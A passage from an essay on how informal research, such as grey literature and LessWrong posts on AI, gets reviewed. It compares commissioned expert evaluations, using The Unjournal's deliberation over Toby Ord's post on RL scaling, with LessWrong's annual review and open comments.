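Reviews that ignore informal sources can also miss much of the available evidence. *What Evidence We Would Miss If We Do Not Use Grey Literature?* (Kamei, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) examined nine software engineering reviews. In one, 38 of 42 guidelines for designing Android apps came from grey literature, though this doesn't show whether the guidelines were good.

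### Commissioned reviews

Experts can also review a post after it is published. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, considered doing this for "How Well Does RL Scale?", an October 2025 post by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argued that reinforcement learning used computing power far less efficiently than the earlier stage of training, and might be near an effective limit. He based the efficiency estimate partly on the slopes of published charts whose axes had no numbers.

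According to The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), Ord's post had drawn a lot of attention, but six months later nobody had independently audited its chain of calculations. By then, new research had suggested that progress levels off at a ceiling that better training methods can raise, and David Manheim had published a critique. In April 2026 the organisers were undecided about whether an evaluation was still worthwhile, whether to check only Ord's numbers or all the newer evidence, and whether to involve Ord.

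An audit of the numbers could still be useful, because people may keep citing the estimate after the debate has moved on. It would also be a much smaller job than reviewing a whole research area, so it could be finished sooner.

LessWrong has a slower process, in which users review older posts each year and vote on which have held up best. The site then features about 50 of them. A post from 2023 became eligible only at the end of 2024. The delay allows time for experiments such as Farquhar and colleagues', but a mistaken claim can spread widely in that time. The Alignment Journal's paid reviewers may be quicker, but they only assess work that authors submit.

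### Open comments or assigned reviewers?

Open comments arrive quickly, and they can come from people no editor would think to ask. Huben responded within weeks of the paper's release, and two newcomers found the problem with imbalanced data. A public exchange also lets readers judge the replies. Roger's post, for example, shows which criticisms the paper's author accepted and which they disputed.

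The best argument for assigned reviewers is that somebody has to read the work. Huben's objection had no comments on LessWrong more than two years later, though Farquhar and colleagues had found it worth testing. An editor can choose a reviewer from outside the forum, who is less likely to share its assumptions. An anonymous reviewer may also find it easier to criticise a popular writer.

It would make sense to start with open comments and commission an expert review of a post once papers begin to cite it as evidence. Reviewing every post would waste experts' time, since most posts make no claim that anyone else relies on. The reviewer should read the comments first, because someone may already have found a mistake.
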